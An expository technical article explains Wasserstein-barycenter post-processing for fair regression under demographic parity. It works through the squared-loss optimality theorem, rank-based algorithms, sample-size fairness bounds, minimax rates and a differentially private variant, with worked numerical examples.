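# Wasserstein-barycenter post-processing for fair regression and classification, and its dependence on squared loss

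## Background: demographic parity, post-processing and transport on a line

Wasserstein-barycenter post-processing adjusts a trained model's predictions, without changing the model, so that every demographic group receives the same distribution of predictions. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and women's scores run lower than men's. A woman whose score is nine tenths of the way up the women's distribution receives the score nine tenths of the way up a common distribution, and men's scores are adjusted in the same way. The common distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average that lies between the women's and men's distributions. If the original model is as accurate as possible under squared error, no other rule that gives the groups the same distribution is more accurate.

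The mathematics comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at the least total cost. Gaspard Monge began the field in 1781 by studying how to move earth. For predictions, which are single numbers on a line, most of the theory reduces to sorting and averaging.

### Prediction and squared loss

Regression predicts a number, such as a salary or a first-year grade average, from recorded information about a person, and classification predicts a category. With two categories, most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of "yes", and answer yes when the score exceeds a threshold. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression* that the score often goes to a human decision maker, and that practitioners tend to resist tools that give them only a yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy. The score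 itself therefore needs to be fair.

A loss function measures how bad each error is. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) describes training as a search within some class of rules for the one with the smallest average loss on a sample, usually with a penalty against overfitting. Squared loss is (y − q)² when the prediction is q and the outcome is y. Without other constraints, the best predictor under squared loss is the regression function f*(x, s), the average outcome among people with features x in group s.

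For example, suppose that people with certain features earn either 20 or 60, in thousands, with equal frequency. Predicting the average, 40, gives a squared loss of 400 each time. Predicting 50 gives a loss of 900 half the time and 100 the other half, or 500 on average. The extra 100 is (50 − 40)². In general, the expected squared loss of a prediction q is the variance of the outcome, which no prediction can reduce, plus the squared distance from q to the average outcome.

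Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, build on this. Since the variance is the same for every predictor, the most accurate fair predictor is the one closest to f*. The problem no longer involves the outcomes, only how far to move the predictions. Squared loss does not suit every purpose, though. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, call it natural when the target is an average but inadequate when the main concern is robustness, extreme outcomes or errors that matter more in one direction than the other.

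### Demographic parity

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that divides people into groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the distribution of predictions is the same in every group. This means the prediction is statistically independent of the attribute, so a person's prediction alone gives no information about their group.

For yes-or-no decisions, demographic parity means equal acceptance rates. United States employment guidelines include a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Parity is much stricter for numerical predictions. A group's cumulative distribution function, F(t), is the share of the group whose prediction is at or below t, and under parity the groups' functions must agree at every t. Disagreement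 is usually measured by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative functions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Chzhen and colleagues define a fair predictor as one for which this distance is zero between every pair of groups.

Equal average predictions do not guarantee demographic parity. Suppose the three people in group A have predictions of 40, 50 and 60, and the three in group B have 20, 50 and 80. Both groups average 50, so group membership is uncorrelated with the prediction. Yet a cutoff at 70 admits one person in three from B and nobody from A, while a cutoff at 30 rejects one in three from B and nobody from A. The cumulative distribution functions differ by 1/3 at both cutoffs, and this is their largest difference, so the KS distance is 1/3.

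Much earlier work settled for the weaker condition. Agarwal and colleagues list regression methods that required only a lack of correlation or agreement on a few summary statistics. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) write that classification researchers required equal average scores because yes-or-no decisions are difficult to optimize directly. They also observe that parity at one threshold does not imply parity at another, so a lender who tightens its cutoff can lose it. They instead required the whole distribution of scores to be the same across groups, a condition they named strong demographic parity, which ensures parity of decisions at every threshold.

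Demographic parity constrains only the predictions, whether or not they are correct, unlike criteria that compare error rates between groups. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not guarantee parity, because a model may be able to reconstruct the attribute from closely correlated features, such as postal code or work history.

### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Oneto and Chiappa (2020) sort methods into three groups by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing methods alter the training data to remove unwanted differences between groups, after which anyone can train an ordinary model on the result. In-processing methods alter the training with a constraint or penalty that pushes the model toward fair outputs. One example is the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues for demographic parity, which rounds predictions to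 a grid and then repeatedly calls an existing learning algorithm on reweighted versions of the problem. Post-processing methods transform the outputs of a finished model, called the base model, without changing the training data or the training.

Post-processing is a natural choice when a model is already in use. An organization may have bought the model without access to its training data, or may have put it through a long approval process that retraining would reopen. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) lists governance, cost and latency as reasons why retraining may be impractical, and cites credit, hiring and healthcare as regulated fields where deployed models face such limits. Post-processing also lets practitioners concentrate on improving ordinary regression methods and leave fairness to a separate final step, as Fukuchi (2025) notes in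 *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*.

In its basic form, the correction requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, because it adjusts the same raw score differently in different groups. The law forbids this in some settings.

### Quantiles and ranks

The correction works by rank, so it has to convert predictions to ranks and back. Each group's cumulative function F converts a prediction x to a within-group rank F(x), the share of the group whose predictions are at or below x. In a group of three with predictions of 30, 40 and 50, the person at 40 has rank 2/3.

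The quantile function Q maps a rank u between 0 and 1 back to a prediction. Formally, Q(u) is the smallest t for which F(t) is at least u. In the group just mentioned, Q(u) is 30 for ranks up to 1/3, then 40 for ranks up to 2/3, and 50 above that. The median, Q(1/2), is 40.

If no single prediction value belongs to a sizeable share of a group, the ranks within that group spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) explains. This holds however high, low or bunched the group's predictions are, so a rank by itself carries no information about the group. Converting all predictions to within-group ranks, and then converting the ranks back into predictions with the same quantile function for everybody, therefore produces demographic parity. Any quantile function achieves this, but the choice affects how much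 accuracy is kept. Ties, where many people share a prediction, make the ranks uneven and need separate treatment.

### Wasserstein distance

The KS distance can show whether two distributions differ, but it is a poor measure of how far apart they are. If every prediction is 50 in one group and 51 in the other, the KS distance is 1, its maximum, and it would still be 1 if the second group's predictions were all 5,000. A distance in the units of the prediction is more useful for judging a correction.

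Wasserstein distances are defined using couplings. A coupling pairs the members of two distributions, splitting members into fractions if necessary, so that everything in one has a partner in the other. The Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂, is the square root of the smallest average squared difference between partners that any coupling achieves.

In general the cheapest coupling can be hard to find. On a line it is always the one that pairs equal ranks: lowest with lowest, median with median, and so on up. To see why, take two values a < b from one distribution and two values c < d from the other. Pairing a with c and b with d is cheaper than the crossed pairing, a with d and b with c, by exactly 2(b − a)(d − c), which is positive. Whenever a coupling contains a crossing, undoing it saves something, and the coupling by rank is the only one with no crossings left. This gives the one-dimensional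 formula

W₂² = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du,

in which Q₁ and Q₂ are the two quantile functions. The distance is the root-mean-square gap between the two curves, taken over all ranks.

For example, suppose group 1 has predictions of 30, 40 and 50, and group 2 has 40, 60 and 80. Pairing them by rank gives gaps of 10, 20 and 30. The squared gaps are 100, 400 and 900, which average about 466.7, so W₂, the square root of that average, is about 21.6. Pairing 40 with 40, 30 with 60 and 50 with 80 gives squared gaps of 0, 900 and 900, which average 600. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the five that don't follow rank all have an average of at least 600.

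The two pairings have different totals because the gaps are squared. With absolute gaps, which define the Wasserstein-1 distance, pairing by rank and the alternative both total 60. Jiang and colleagues show that the Wasserstein-1 distance is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so it is closely tied to thresholds. For regression under squared loss, the relevant distance is W₂.

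### The barycenter, and why it is not the pooled distribution

The barycenter of several distributions is the one that minimizes the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein-2 distances to all of them, with each group's share of the population as its weight. On a line the formula above splits this into a separate problem at each rank u: find the number q with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' values at that rank. The answer is their weighted average. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂, the barycenter's quantile function is

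Q(u) = p₁Q₁(u) + p₂Q₂(u).

If the groups in the worked example are equal shares of the population, their barycenter is at 35, 50 and 65. If group 1 makes up three quarters of the population, the barycenter moves toward that group, to 32.5, 45 and 57.5.

The barycenter differs from the pooled distribution, which combines everyone's predictions and ignores groups. Pooling averages the groups' cumulative distribution functions, whereas the barycenter averages their quantile functions. Pooling the example groups gives 30, 40, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The mean is 50, the same as the barycenter's, and mapping both groups to the pooled distribution would also produce demographic parity. However, the average squared movement would be about 183.3, compared with 116.7 for the barycenter.

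An example with invented SAT scores from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) shows why. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. With equal weights, the common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, both halfway between the groups' values. A woman at 750 and a man at 500, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both move to 625. Pooling equal numbers of women and men would also give a mean of 475, but the standard deviation would be about 109, larger than either group's. The 150-point gap between the group means adds to the spread of the pooled distribution, so scores have to move further to match it.

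### Origins

Feldman and colleagues proposed the rank-preserving move to repair a data set rather than a model's predictions. They mapped each input feature separately to a distribution whose value at each rank was the median of the groups' values at that rank. They argued that an employer using the repaired data could still prefer stronger applicants to weaker ones, since ranks within a group stayed the same. With two groups, the midpoint serves as the median, so the target is the equal-weight barycenter. Their evidence for the method's accuracy came from experiments.

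del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, a paper that later work cites as Gordaliza and colleagues (2019), supplied a bound. Let K be a limit on how steeply the probability of a positive outcome can change as the features change. Then the best classifier on the repaired data has an error rate at most 2√2·K·√D above that of the best classifier on the original data with the sensitive attribute included, where D is the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein-2 distances between the groups' original distributions and the common one. The barycenter makes D as small as possible, which gave the first theoretical reason to prefer it. del Barrio and colleagues were careful to add that an upper bound offers only guidance, since the true loss may be smaller and some other target might do better.

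## The most accurate predictor with equal distributions under squared loss

For regression under squared loss, no common distribution preserves more accuracy than the barycenter. Chzhen and colleagues proved this in 2020, as did Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020). The earlier error bound that del Barrio and colleagues gave for repaired data supported using the barycenter but did not rule out a better alternative.

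### The theorem and a worked example

Suppose there are finitely many groups and the predictor may use each person's group. Let pₛ be the share of the population in group s. Let νₛ be the distribution of the regression function f* within that group, with cumulative distribution function Fₛ and quantile function Qₛ. Chzhen and colleagues assume that each νₛ has a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the share of the group with predictions in that interval. Then

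min E[(f*(X, S) − g(X, S))²] = min Σₛ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν).

On the left, E is the average over the population, and g ranges over all predictors that satisfy demographic parity. On the right, ν ranges over all distributions on the line, so the right side is the barycenter objective at its smallest. The predictor that reaches the minimum on the left is

g*(x, s) = Σₜ pₜ Qₜ(u), where u = Fₛ(f*(x, s)).

The predictor finds a person's within-group rank u, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages those predictions, weighted by the groups' shares.

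For example, suppose the predictions are salaries in thousands. Group A is 25% of people, with predictions spread evenly from 20 to 40. Group B is the other 75%, with predictions spread evenly from 30 to 70. The quantile functions are 20 + 20u for A and 30 + 40u for B. Their weighted average is 27.5 + 35u, so the barycenter is spread evenly from 27.5 to 62.5. An A member at 30 and a B member at 50 are both at rank 1/2 in their groups, so both receive 45.

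| Rank | A before | B before | Both after | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 27.5 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 40 | 36.25 | +11.25 | −3.75 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 50 | 45 | +15 | −5 |
| 3/4 | 35 | 60 | 53.75 | +18.75 | −6.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 62.5 | +22.5 | −7.5 |

At every rank, A moves three times as far as B because B has three times as many people and so gets three times the weight in the average. The correction also changes distances within each group. Two people who were 10 apart end up 17.5 apart if they are in A and 8.75 apart if they are in B.

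### Why no fair predictor does better

The first step of the proof is to remove the outcomes from the problem. An outcome differs from f* by noise that averages zero among people with the same features and group, so a predictor's expected loss is a fixed amount plus its average squared distance from f*, as in the background on squared loss. The task is then to find the fair predictor g closest to f*.

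Now take any fair g at all, however elaborate its use of the features. Demographic parity means that its predictions have one distribution, ν, in both groups. Each member of A has an original prediction and a new one, so g in effect pairs the values in A's original distribution with values in ν. Such a pairing is a coupling, and by definition no coupling has an average squared gap below W₂²(ν_A, ν). The same holds for B. Weighting the groups by their shares gives

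E[(f* − g)²] ≥ p_A W₂²(ν_A, ν) + p_B W₂²(ν_B, ν).

The right side is at least the minimum of the barycenter objective, so no fair predictor can be closer to f* than this minimum.

Le Gouic and colleagues prove a more general form of this lower bound, in which each group may have its own distribution of predictions. This form covers any fairness rule that depends only on those distributions, such as a cap on how much average predictions may vary between groups. The bound is exact for all such rules if the groups' original distributions have densities. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same distribution, which makes this a barycenter problem.

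To reach the bound for a given ν, a predictor must move each group's predictions to ν with the smallest possible average squared movement. On a line, pairing equal ranks achieves this, by the uncrossing argument given earlier, so the best rule sends a prediction z in group s to Q(Fₛ(z)), where Q is the quantile function of ν. In the example, moving A to the barycenter this way gives an average squared movement of 243.75. If the rule instead reversed A's order, so that the lowest-paid member received the highest value, A would end up with the same distribution and parity would still hold, but the average squared movement would be about 477.

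The order-preserving rule is also fair, because it applies the same quantile function to everyone's within-group rank. So for each ν there is a fair predictor whose squared distance from f* is exactly Σₛ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν), and it remains only to choose ν.

That choice is the barycenter problem, which separates by rank. To see why the weighted mean Q̄(u) of the groups' values is best at rank u, compare it with any candidate value q:

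Σₛ pₛ (Qₛ(u) − q)² = Σₛ pₛ (Qₛ(u) − Q̄(u))² + (q − Q̄(u))².

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q is the weighted mean. At rank 1/2 in the example, the groups' values are 30 and 50, and their weighted mean is 45. Choosing 45 gives a weighted squared distance of 0.25 × 15² + 0.75 × 5² = 75. Choosing the unweighted midpoint, 40, gives 100, which is 75 plus the square of the 5-point difference between 40 and 45.

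A quantile function can never decrease as the rank increases. An average of functions with that property has it too, so Q̄ is a quantile function, and the best values chosen separately at each rank can all be used together. This completes the proof.

Averaging the last identity over all ranks shows that any other common distribution would increase the squared distance from f* by exactly W₂² between that distribution and the barycenter. In the example, the barycenter correction has a squared distance of 81.25. Raising A to B's distribution and leaving B alone would also satisfy parity, as would predicting 45 for everybody, but their squared distances would be about 108.3 and 183.3, respectively.

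For two groups, Wang and colleagues reach the same solution by a different decomposition. They write the average squared movement as the squared change in the weighted average of the two quantile functions, plus p₁p₂ times the squared change in the gap between them. Parity requires the gap to be zero at every rank, so the second term is unavoidable. Since parity does not restrict the weighted average, the best correction leaves it unchanged.

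The result also makes the computation much easier. Imposing a fairness constraint on data typically produces a non-convex optimization problem, as Feng and colleagues point out, and such problems are hard to solve reliably. But every rule of the form Q(Fₛ(f*(x, s))) satisfies parity, whatever the quantile function Q. If we search only among rules of this form, we can drop the constraint and look for a single quantile function Q instead of searching over all functions of a person's features. Under squared loss, Q has a formula, so no search is needed.

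### How much of this was new

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published referees' reports on the paper by Chzhen and colleagues. One referee found the theorem "not very surprising" because earlier work on classification had connected fair predictors with Wasserstein barycenters. Another thought the method looked like a modification of Jiang and colleagues' method, and raised the paper's score after the authors replied.

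The connection was already familiar. Del Barrio and colleagues had used the barycenter to minimize an upper bound on classification error, and Le Gouic and colleagues say that Jiang and colleagues did something similar with a Wasserstein-1 barycenter. The 2020 theorem instead gives an equality between two minima and identifies the predictor that attains them.

Its optimality depends on starting from f*, which nobody knows exactly. Applied to another base model, the same formula produces the fair predictor closest to that model. Le Gouic and colleagues call this the model's projection to fairness. It may not be the most accurate fair predictor. For instance, if the base model ranks the members of a group in the wrong order, the corrected model keeps that order.

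### Why the groups' distributions must have no atoms

An atom is a single value that a positive share of a group receives. Suppose the model in the example predicted 30 for every member of A, and B stayed as before. The barycenter would then spread evenly from 30 to 60. Everyone in A has a prediction at or below 30, so they would all have rank 1, and the formula would give them all 60. B's members would still be spread from 30 to 60, so parity would fail badly.

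Every member of A has the prediction 30, so a fixed rule that uses only the original prediction and the group must give them all the same new value and can't spread them over the barycenter. Such a rule can restore parity only by giving everyone in the other group that value too. Less extreme atoms are common in practice. For example, a decision tree sorts people into a limited number of categories and predicts the same number for everyone in a category.

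The lower bound in the proof holds even when there are atoms, because it relies only on the definition of the Wasserstein distance, but the construction of a predictor that reaches the bound can fail. Le Gouic and colleagues fix this by allowing randomness. A person at an atom draws a rank at random from the ranks that the atom covers and receives the barycenter's value at that rank. In the example, each A member would draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and receive the corresponding salary between 30 and 60. This achieves parity at the smallest possible squared distance, but two people with identical records can receive very different predictions.

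Assuming a density rules out atoms, but is slightly stronger than the theorem requires. *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) assumes only that no group's distribution has an atom and that every group's predictions have a finite average square. The first condition makes the ranks spread evenly, and the second keeps the Wasserstein-2 distances finite.

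### The salary reading and the change in total pay

Chzhen and colleagues interpret the formula through hiring. Let x be a candidate's CV, s the candidate's group and f*(x, s) the salary that the market currently pays such a candidate, which may reflect discrimination. For a candidate x in group 1, find a candidate x̄ in group 2 who has the same rank by market salary within their own group. The fair salary for both is

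p₁ f*(x, 1) + p₂ f*(x̄, 2).

In the example, the A candidate at 30 has a counterpart in B at 50, and both receive 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 50 = 45. The principle is that candidates with the same within-group rank should receive the same salary. The match depends only on the rank of the market salary, so the two candidates' CVs may have little in common.

The weight on a candidate's own market salary is their group's share of the population. Members of a small group therefore receive a salary close to their counterpart's in the large group, while members of the large group stay close to their own market salary. With more than two groups, each candidate has a counterpart in every other group, and the fair salary averages the market salaries of the candidate and all these counterparts. Le Gouic and colleagues observe that if f* were already close to fair, the counterparts' predictions would nearly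 agree, and the correction would change little.

Chzhen and colleagues also calculate what fairness adds to the wage bill. Before the correction, the two matched candidates cost f*(x, 1) + f*(x̄, 2) together. Afterward they cost twice the fair salary. Since p₁ + p₂ = 1, the difference is

Δ = (p₂ − p₁)(f*(x̄, 2) − f*(x, 1)).

(The published formula misprints x as x̄ in the last term.) If group 2 is the majority, Δ is positive whenever the majority candidate has the higher market salary. For the matched pair in the example, Δ is 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the pair's total pay rises from 80 to 90.

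This change for one matched pair doesn't carry over to the population, which has three B members for every A member. At rank 1/2, the A member gains 15 and three B members lose 5 each, so the changes cancel. The same happens at every rank, so the average salary is 45 both before and after the correction. Under squared loss, the correction always preserves the population average, because the barycenter's mean is the weighted average of the groups' means.

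An employer may still pay more or less in total. Suppose a firm hires equal numbers from A and B, spread evenly over the ranks, but uses the correction with the population's weights of 25% and 75%. Its wage bill rises by an average of 10 for each pair of hires, one from A and one from B. The total stays fixed only when the weights match the mix of people who receive the predictions.

### Predictions made of several numbers

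Some models predict a vector, meaning a list of numbers, such as a student's grades in three subjects. Vectors have no single order from lowest to highest, so they cannot be ranked. Chzhen and colleagues consider only predictions of a single number. Le Gouic and colleagues consider single numbers in one version of their paper and vectors in another.

They prove that for vectors, the most accurate predictor satisfying demographic parity is still a weighted average of matched predictions, one from each group, provided that each group's distribution of f* has a density. The matching is the solution to a different optimization problem. It divides the groups' predictions into sets that each contain one prediction from every group, say z₁ to zₖ, with weighted average b = p₁z₁ + … + pₖzₖ. For each set, we compute the weighted sum of squared distances from its members to b, and the matching is the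 division that makes the average of these sums smallest. Each person's corrected prediction is the average b of the set that contains their original prediction.

When each prediction is a single number, the sets with the smallest loss are those whose members all have the same within-group rank, which recovers the formula with quantile functions. In higher dimensions there is usually no such formula, and transport maps replace the ranks. One map takes a person's prediction from their own group's distribution to the barycenter, and others take it from there to the matching prediction in each group. These maps have to be computed numerically, and Le Gouic and colleagues warn that the available algorithms perform well only when the vectors have few components. Feng and colleagues credit Li and colleagues (2024) with extending the method of Chzhen and colleagues to predictions with several components,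 again under squared loss.

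## Computing the correction from data and the fairness it guarantees

The barycenter formula depends on the regression function f*, each group's share of the population, and the distribution of f* within each group, none of which is known exactly. Chzhen and colleagues plug in estimates of all three. Estimating f* requires labeled records, which include the outcome, but the other estimates need only unlabeled records, which give a person's features and group. For these estimates, a bank can therefore use loan applications that it turned down, although it will never learn whether those applicants would have repaid.

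### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm starts with a trained base model, a sample of unlabeled records from each group, and an estimate of each group's share of the population.

1. Split each group's unlabeled sample into two equal halves. The "rank half" will show where a new prediction stands within its group. The "value half" will show which prediction stands at a given rank.
2. Run the base model on every record, and add to each prediction a small random number drawn evenly from the interval between −σ and σ. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a very small σ, such as 0.00001.
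3. Sort the predictions in each half from lowest to highest.
4. When a new person arrives, compute the base model's prediction and add fresh noise of the same kind. The person's estimated rank is the share of their group's rank half that lies at or below the result.
5. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group's value half, and average these predictions, weighting each group by its estimated share.

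In the earlier salary example, group A is 25% of people and group B is 75%. Suppose there are 8 unlabeled records from A and 16 from B. The predictions in A's rank half are 22, 27, 33 and 38, and those in its value half are 21, 26, 34 and 39. The predictions in B's value half are 32, 38, 41, 47, 54, 58, 63 and 69. A new member of A has a prediction of 31. Two of the four predictions in A's rank half are below 31, so the estimated rank is 1/2. At that rank, the value is 26 in A's value half (the second of four) and 47 in B's (the fourth of eight). The corrected prediction is 0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 47 = 41.75. With the true distributions it would be 46.75, so samples this small can cause a large error.

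Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of N log N steps for a group with N records, but it happens only once. Finding a new person's rank then takes on the order of log N steps, because each comparison in a binary search discards half of the remaining list. In a rank half of 500,000 records, about 19 comparisons are enough.

The noise in steps 2 and 4 breaks ties, which makes it a practical form of the randomization that Le Gouic and colleagues use for atoms. In both methods, people with tied predictions can receive very different corrected predictions. The same person's corrected prediction can also change greatly if the system computes it twice, because the noise is fresh each time. The noise is small, so it makes almost no difference for a person whose prediction is not tied or nearly tied with others.

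Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025) present *EquiPy*, an open-source Python package for the correction, with a default σ of 0.0001. They advise against fitting the correction on the records used to train the base model. A model often fits its training records unusually closely, so its predictions for them may be distributed differently from those for new people.

### Two bounds on the remaining gap

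Chzhen and colleagues prove two bounds on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between any two groups' corrected predictions. Let n be the number of unlabeled records in the smaller of the two groups, counting both halves. When each group's distribution of predictions is averaged over the random draw of the data, the distance between the two distributions is at most 2/(n + 2), and it is zero if the groups' samples are the same size. For a correction fitted to a single draw, the expected distance is at most 6/√(n + 1).

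| Unlabeled records in the smaller group | Bound on the gap after averaging over samples | Bound on the expected gap of a fitted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

The averaged bound comes from a fact about ranks. A new member of A and the four people in A's rank half are all random draws from the same distribution, and the noise rules out ties, so the new member is equally likely to be in any of the five positions. The new member's estimated rank is therefore 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, each with probability 1/5, whatever A's distribution is. If B's rank half also had four people, B's ranks would have the same probabilities.

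The algorithm then converts both groups' ranks into predictions with the same function. It computes that function from the value halves, which are independent of the rank halves, so if the two groups' ranks have equal probabilities, their predictions do too. The algorithm splits the data to get this independence. With eight people in B's rank half, B's ranks come in ninths instead of fifths, and the groups' cumulative distributions can differ by at most 1/5, which matches the formula's 2/(8 + 2).

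However, these probabilities average over the random draw of the sample. They would describe an organization that collected new data and refitted the correction for every applicant, but a real organization fits the correction once and uses it for many people. If A's rank half happens to contain too many high predictions, every later member of A tends to receive too low a rank until somebody refits the correction. The averaged bound lets this error cancel against opposite errors that other samples might have produced.

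The bound for a fitted correction averages the size of the gap over possible fits, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's cumulative distribution function is likely to be from the true one. For m independent draws from any distribution, the expected largest difference between the two functions is at most √(π/(2m)). An error of this kind in either group's ranks adds to the gap between the groups. Since the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, halving the gap takes about four times as much data.

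In practice the gap is usually smaller than the bound. When the two groups each have n records, a standard large-sample approximation gives an expected gap of about 1.7/√n, which is 0.055 for 1,000 records per group and 0.017 for 10,000. This is an average over possible fits, so a particular fit can have a larger gap. An organization that wants to know the gap for its own correction should measure it on new records.

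Neither bound depends on the loss function, the base model or its accuracy, because the proofs use only ranks. A model that predicts at random would satisfy both bounds after the correction. Both bounds would also hold if step 5 used the median of the groups' values, or any other common quantile function computed from the value halves. Squared loss only determines which common distribution is most accurate.

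The bounds hold only if the unlabeled records are independent draws from the same population as the people who later receive predictions, and if they record each person's group correctly. If a lender starts to attract a different kind of applicant, the old records used to compute ranks no longer describe the new applicants. The size of the smallest group also limits the bounds. If a group is 2% of the population, a random sample of 50,000 people contains only about 1,000 of its members.

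### How close the result is to the best fair predictor

Chzhen and colleagues also bound the average absolute difference between the fitted correction and g*, the most accurate predictor with demographic parity. Suppose that there are K groups with shares pₛ, that group s has Nₛ unlabeled records, and that N people's group memberships go into estimating the shares. Up to a constant factor, the difference is at most the largest of

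1/√b, Σₛ pₛ/√Nₛ, and √(K/N).

The term 1/√b is the base model's error, where b grows with the number of labeled records. The sum is the error from estimating the groups' distributions, and √(K/N) is the error from estimating their shares. If unlabeled records are plentiful, the base model's error dominates, so improving the corrected predictions means improving the base model.

This bound needs much stronger assumptions than the fairness bounds. For almost every person, the probability that the base model's prediction differs from f* by more than δ must be at most c·exp(−Cbδ²), where c and C are constants. Linear regression and nearest-neighbor methods satisfy this under suitable conditions. The noise σ must also be small compared with the other errors. Within each group, the density of f* must lie between two positive constants.

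The density matters because the correction turns predictions into ranks and back. In the salary example, A's predictions are spread evenly from 20 to 40, so an error of 1 in the base prediction changes the rank by 0.05. The barycenter is 35 wide, so the corrected prediction changes by 1.75. If A's predictions were all between 29 and 31, the same error could change the rank by 0.5 and the corrected prediction by half the width of the barycenter. A very high density therefore magnifies errors when the algorithm computes ranks, and a very low density magnifies them when it converts ranks back into predictions, because a small error in rank can then mean a large difference in value.

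Chzhen and colleagues concede that the lower limit on the density is a strong assumption. For instance, it excludes the normal distribution, whose density approaches zero in the tails. They expect a milder condition on the tails could replace it, and their method performed well in experiments without it. They think the upper limit is necessary. The constant in the bound depends on both limits, which are unknown in practice, so the bound shows how quickly the error shrinks but not how large it is for a particular data set.

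### Whether another method could learn faster

Post-processing enforces fairness only after training. Fukuchi shows that, under certain conditions, no method that takes fairness into account during training can improve on the rate at which a well-designed post-processing method becomes more accurate with more data.

The result concerns worst-case error, which is an algorithm's expected squared error on whichever population in a given class it does worst on. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm can achieve. For the fair version, Fukuchi measures error as the squared distance from g* and allows only algorithms whose predictions approach exact parity as the samples grow.

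Fukuchi proves that the fair minimax error is at least as large as the minimax error of ordinary regression for one group. Chzhen and colleagues had given a reason to expect this: in some populations f* already satisfies parity, so finding g* means finding f*. In the other direction, the fair minimax error is at most a constant times

L² Σₛ wₛEₛ + (ñ/ln ñ)^(−α/(α+β)).

Here Eₛ is the minimax error of ordinary regression in group s, wₛ is the group's weight, and ñ is the smallest ratio of sample size to weight in any group. The last term is the error from estimating the transport maps, which send each original prediction to its corrected value. It shrinks faster when simple functions approximate the maps well (a larger α) and when there are fewer candidate maps (a smaller β). If ordinary regression is harder than estimating the transport maps, and no group's sample is too small for its weight,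 the upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate, so correcting a rate-optimal regression gives a fair regression that is also rate-optimal.

This will often be the case, because a transport map has one input, the original prediction, while a regression function usually has several. Suppose that both are smooth enough to have two bounded derivatives, and that the regression function has three inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error of the regression shrinks like n^(−4/7) and that of the transport maps like n^(−4/5). With 10,000 records, and leaving out constants, these are about 0.005 and 0.0006. (In Fukuchi's own example, the exponent for regression lacks a factor of 2 that the standard result for squared error includes.)

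The theorem requires that the class of populations not build in knowledge of how the groups differ. The transport maps must not stretch or compress distances by more than a factor L, and a further condition in effect rules out predictions that fall into widely separated clumps. These assumptions are weaker in some respects than those of Chzhen and colleagues. In particular, the base model needs only a bound on its expected squared error. Fukuchi's claim that the new result allows rates faster than n^(−1/2), while the earlier bound does not, is misleading because the earlier bound is for absolute error and the new one is for squared error. An absolute error of n^(−1/2) corresponds to a squared error of 1/n, and Fukuchi's term for the transport maps shrinks no faster than 1/n.

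Fukuchi's algorithm trains the base model on half of the labeled records and uses the other half to fit the transport maps, by solving an optimization problem over a restricted family of functions. Fukuchi acknowledges that this problem may be hard to solve. The algorithm guarantees parity only in the limit of large samples, whereas the sorting method has explicit bounds for every sample size.

Other researchers have proved related results for weaker fairness requirements. Wang and colleagues give convergence rates for an estimator that lets the groups' distributions differ by a chosen amount. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, derive error bounds for a method that enforces parity only in the tails.

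### A differentially private version

The sorting method stores individual people's predictions and its outputs depend on them, so someone who studies enough outputs might learn about a person in the sample. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that limits this risk. Differential privacy with parameter ε means that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

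The private algorithm first divides the range of possible predictions into k equal bins. The user must choose this range from general knowledge, because taking it from the data would reveal something about the people in the data. The algorithm rounds each prediction to the middle of its bin, computes the share of the sample in each combination of group and bin, and adds random noise to every share. The noise in each share is typically equivalent to about 2/ε people, or 2 people when ε is 1 and 20 when ε is 0.1.

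The noisy shares may not form a proper distribution. Some can be negative, which makes a group's running total fall from one bin to the next, whereas a cumulative distribution function never decreases. The algorithm repairs each drop by moving the totals to the midpoint between the high value before it and the low value after it. It also sets totals below 0 to 0 and totals above 1 to 1.

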